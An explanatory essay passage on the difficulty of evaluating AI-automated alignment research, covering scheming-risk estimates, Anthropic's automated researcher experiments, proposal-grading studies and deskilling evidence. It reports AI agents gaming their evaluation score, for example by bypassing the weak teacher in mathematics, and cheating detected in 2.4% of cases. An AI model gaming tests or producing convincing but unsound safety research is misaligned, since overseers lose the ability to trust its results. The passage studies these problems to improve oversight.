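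People have a good record of judging normal science, and Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is of this kind. Their record in conceptual research is weaker, and philosophers and futurists still disagree about most of the big questions. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research in his sense, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test it with experiments and mathematics. He proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to develop and test better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

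Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they worry that AI agents will produce convincing but unsound research even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. For example, before releasing a new model, a company would want an overall estimate of the chance that the model is "scheming", meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they have to judge what many indirect results together imply, and they have no test for whether their judgment is right.

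Correct papers can add up to a wrong estimate. Suppose a company starts with even odds that a new model is scheming. It has ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper. The odds of safety would then be only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming 33%. A reviewer who checked each paper separately might find nothing wrong.

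Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to spot than those of human researchers. They argue that training on human approval leaves the errors that people tend to miss. Models also make mistakes that few people would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. And copies of one model may repeat the same mistake in hundreds of papers. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often these problems occur, but the experiments by Wen and colleagues give the argument about training some support, at least where the judge can't check the work.

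One reply is that people can rerun experiments. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

(trained model − weak teacher) / (best possible − weak teacher)

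The score measures how much of the gap between the weak teacher's accuracy and the strong model's potential accuracy is closed by training. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the strong model could reach 80%, and training brings it to 75%, the score is 0.75. Two researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

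The agents also tried to game the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result. Anthropic chose the problem because it had a single objective score, and says most alignment problems are not so neat. It thinks evaluating research could become a bigger bottleneck than coming up with ideas.

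*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) also used tests fixed in advance, for failures such as deception and sycophancy. After six hours, the AI agents' methods on average beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could keep improving their methods against the tests, while each researcher had up to eight hours to develop one idea. The team detected cheating in 2.4% of cases and excluded it.

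Reruns show whether a method achieves its score, and further tests can show whether it works elsewhere, as they did with Sonnet 4. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that the final test of a safety assessment is to release the model. Researchers in most fields can learn from a failure and try again, whereas they might not get that chance with a sufficiently dangerous model. Carlsmith largely accepts this difference in stakes, and also that combining the evidence into a safety assessment is partly a conceptual judgment. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the extent to which better experiments can improve that judgment.

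Another reply is that experts already judge work beyond their own abilities. A physicist who could not have thought of relativity could still test its predictions. Carlsmith adds that the first aim is only to get research as good as the best human experts' work, and people who could solve alignment themselves would have to be able to recognise such research. But when people judge a colleague's work, they also know something about the colleague. A manager's checks may catch an employee's honest coding mistakes but miss bugs he hid on purpose, which is acceptable if she has good reason to think he wouldn't hide any. She usually knows less about how an AI came to write what it did, so she has to rely more on the work itself.

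### Ten researchers grade AI proposals

Ten AI safety researchers graded 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 for *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of AI models' research judgment. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them graded each set of three proposals, with about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their scores in pairs and could revise them.

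The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher in the other pair. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not make the researchers agree more overall. They agreed clearly more often than chance only on the judgments they felt strongly confident about after discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. This suggests that talking to a colleague mainly helped them recognise which of their opinions to trust, but the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance.

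Agreement isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% means each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% means about 80%. If the researchers share a bias, they will agree more often without being right more often. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we can't tell from the study who was right.

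Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time or expertise would help with those. But 23% came from different expectations about what would happen, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from different views about how much importance, feasibility and novelty matter. Reading more carefully would not settle many of these.

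In a separate comparison, researchers chose AI-written proposals over human ones about half the time. This doesn't show that the AI's proposals were as good as the human ones, because the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time. They might have produced the same result even if one group of proposals had been much better.

The team also slipped two AI-written proposals, which it considered the best of 40, into a real selection meeting for a research fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and none of the selectors noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues think the selectors missed this partly because hurried reviewers can see so little, and partly because models can write good proposals.

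AI judges don't yet solve this problem. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of a selected set of clearer cases, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) had models compare sound experiment plans with versions containing a planted flaw, and the best of them picked the sound plan 77.9% of the time. The models tended to favour flawed plans that looked more specific or conventional.

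Judging proposals is also different from judging finished work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two researchers who rejected AI-written papers on their own questions had complete papers to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come closer to measuring a catch rate for safety research. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help.

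### Does judgment survive reliance on AI?

People who rely on AI may lose some of the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. Afterwards, the doctors used the system for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

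The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so long experience does not seem to have prevented the decline.

However, the study was observational, and it compared different patients before and after. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations in all, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. When they used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier rate without it. That difference could be due to chance, or something besides the doctors' skill may have changed. The study is a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI,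 but it doesn't prove that AI made them worse.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (2026) describes a study that found a similar pattern. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real or fake. They were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. But by the fourth week, their accuracy without it on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of them said they felt they were improving, even as their performance fell.

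MIT News mentions no comparison group that judged news for a month without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. The study also used only about 50 news items and focused on the United States and Britain. How the chatbot helped seems to have made a difference. People later did better alone when it had asked them guiding questions than when it had just given answers, although the questions took longer. A reviewer who wants to keep her skills might therefore ask an AI what to look for rather than for the answer.

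Even if AI is always available, it matters whether people can work without it. A reviewer helps mainly when the AI is wrong, and then she has to rely on her own judgment. If her judgment has weakened, she may do well with the AI on most days and still miss more of its errors.

### Does expertise protect a reviewer?

Experts miss many errors even when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little. If three reviewers each catch 30% of the errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. They will catch fewer if they tend to overlook the same errors.

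Expertise gave some protection in the mammogram experiment with planted advice, but even the very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in 2009 they jointly concluded that it deserves trust only when the subject has stable patterns and the expert has had long practice with good feedback about them. Maintainers who review code often learn within weeks whether a change broke something. Someone who assesses the long-term safety of a new kind of AI may never have seen a comparable assessment succeed or fail, even after years in the field. Even a maintainer's feedback is mostly about human mistakes, so she might miss a kind of mistake that only models make.

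The expertise a reviewer needs may also have little to do with producing the work. A contract lawyer could have summarized the supplier contract better than the manager could, but he might have judged clause 31 unimportant if he didn't know the manager's plans.
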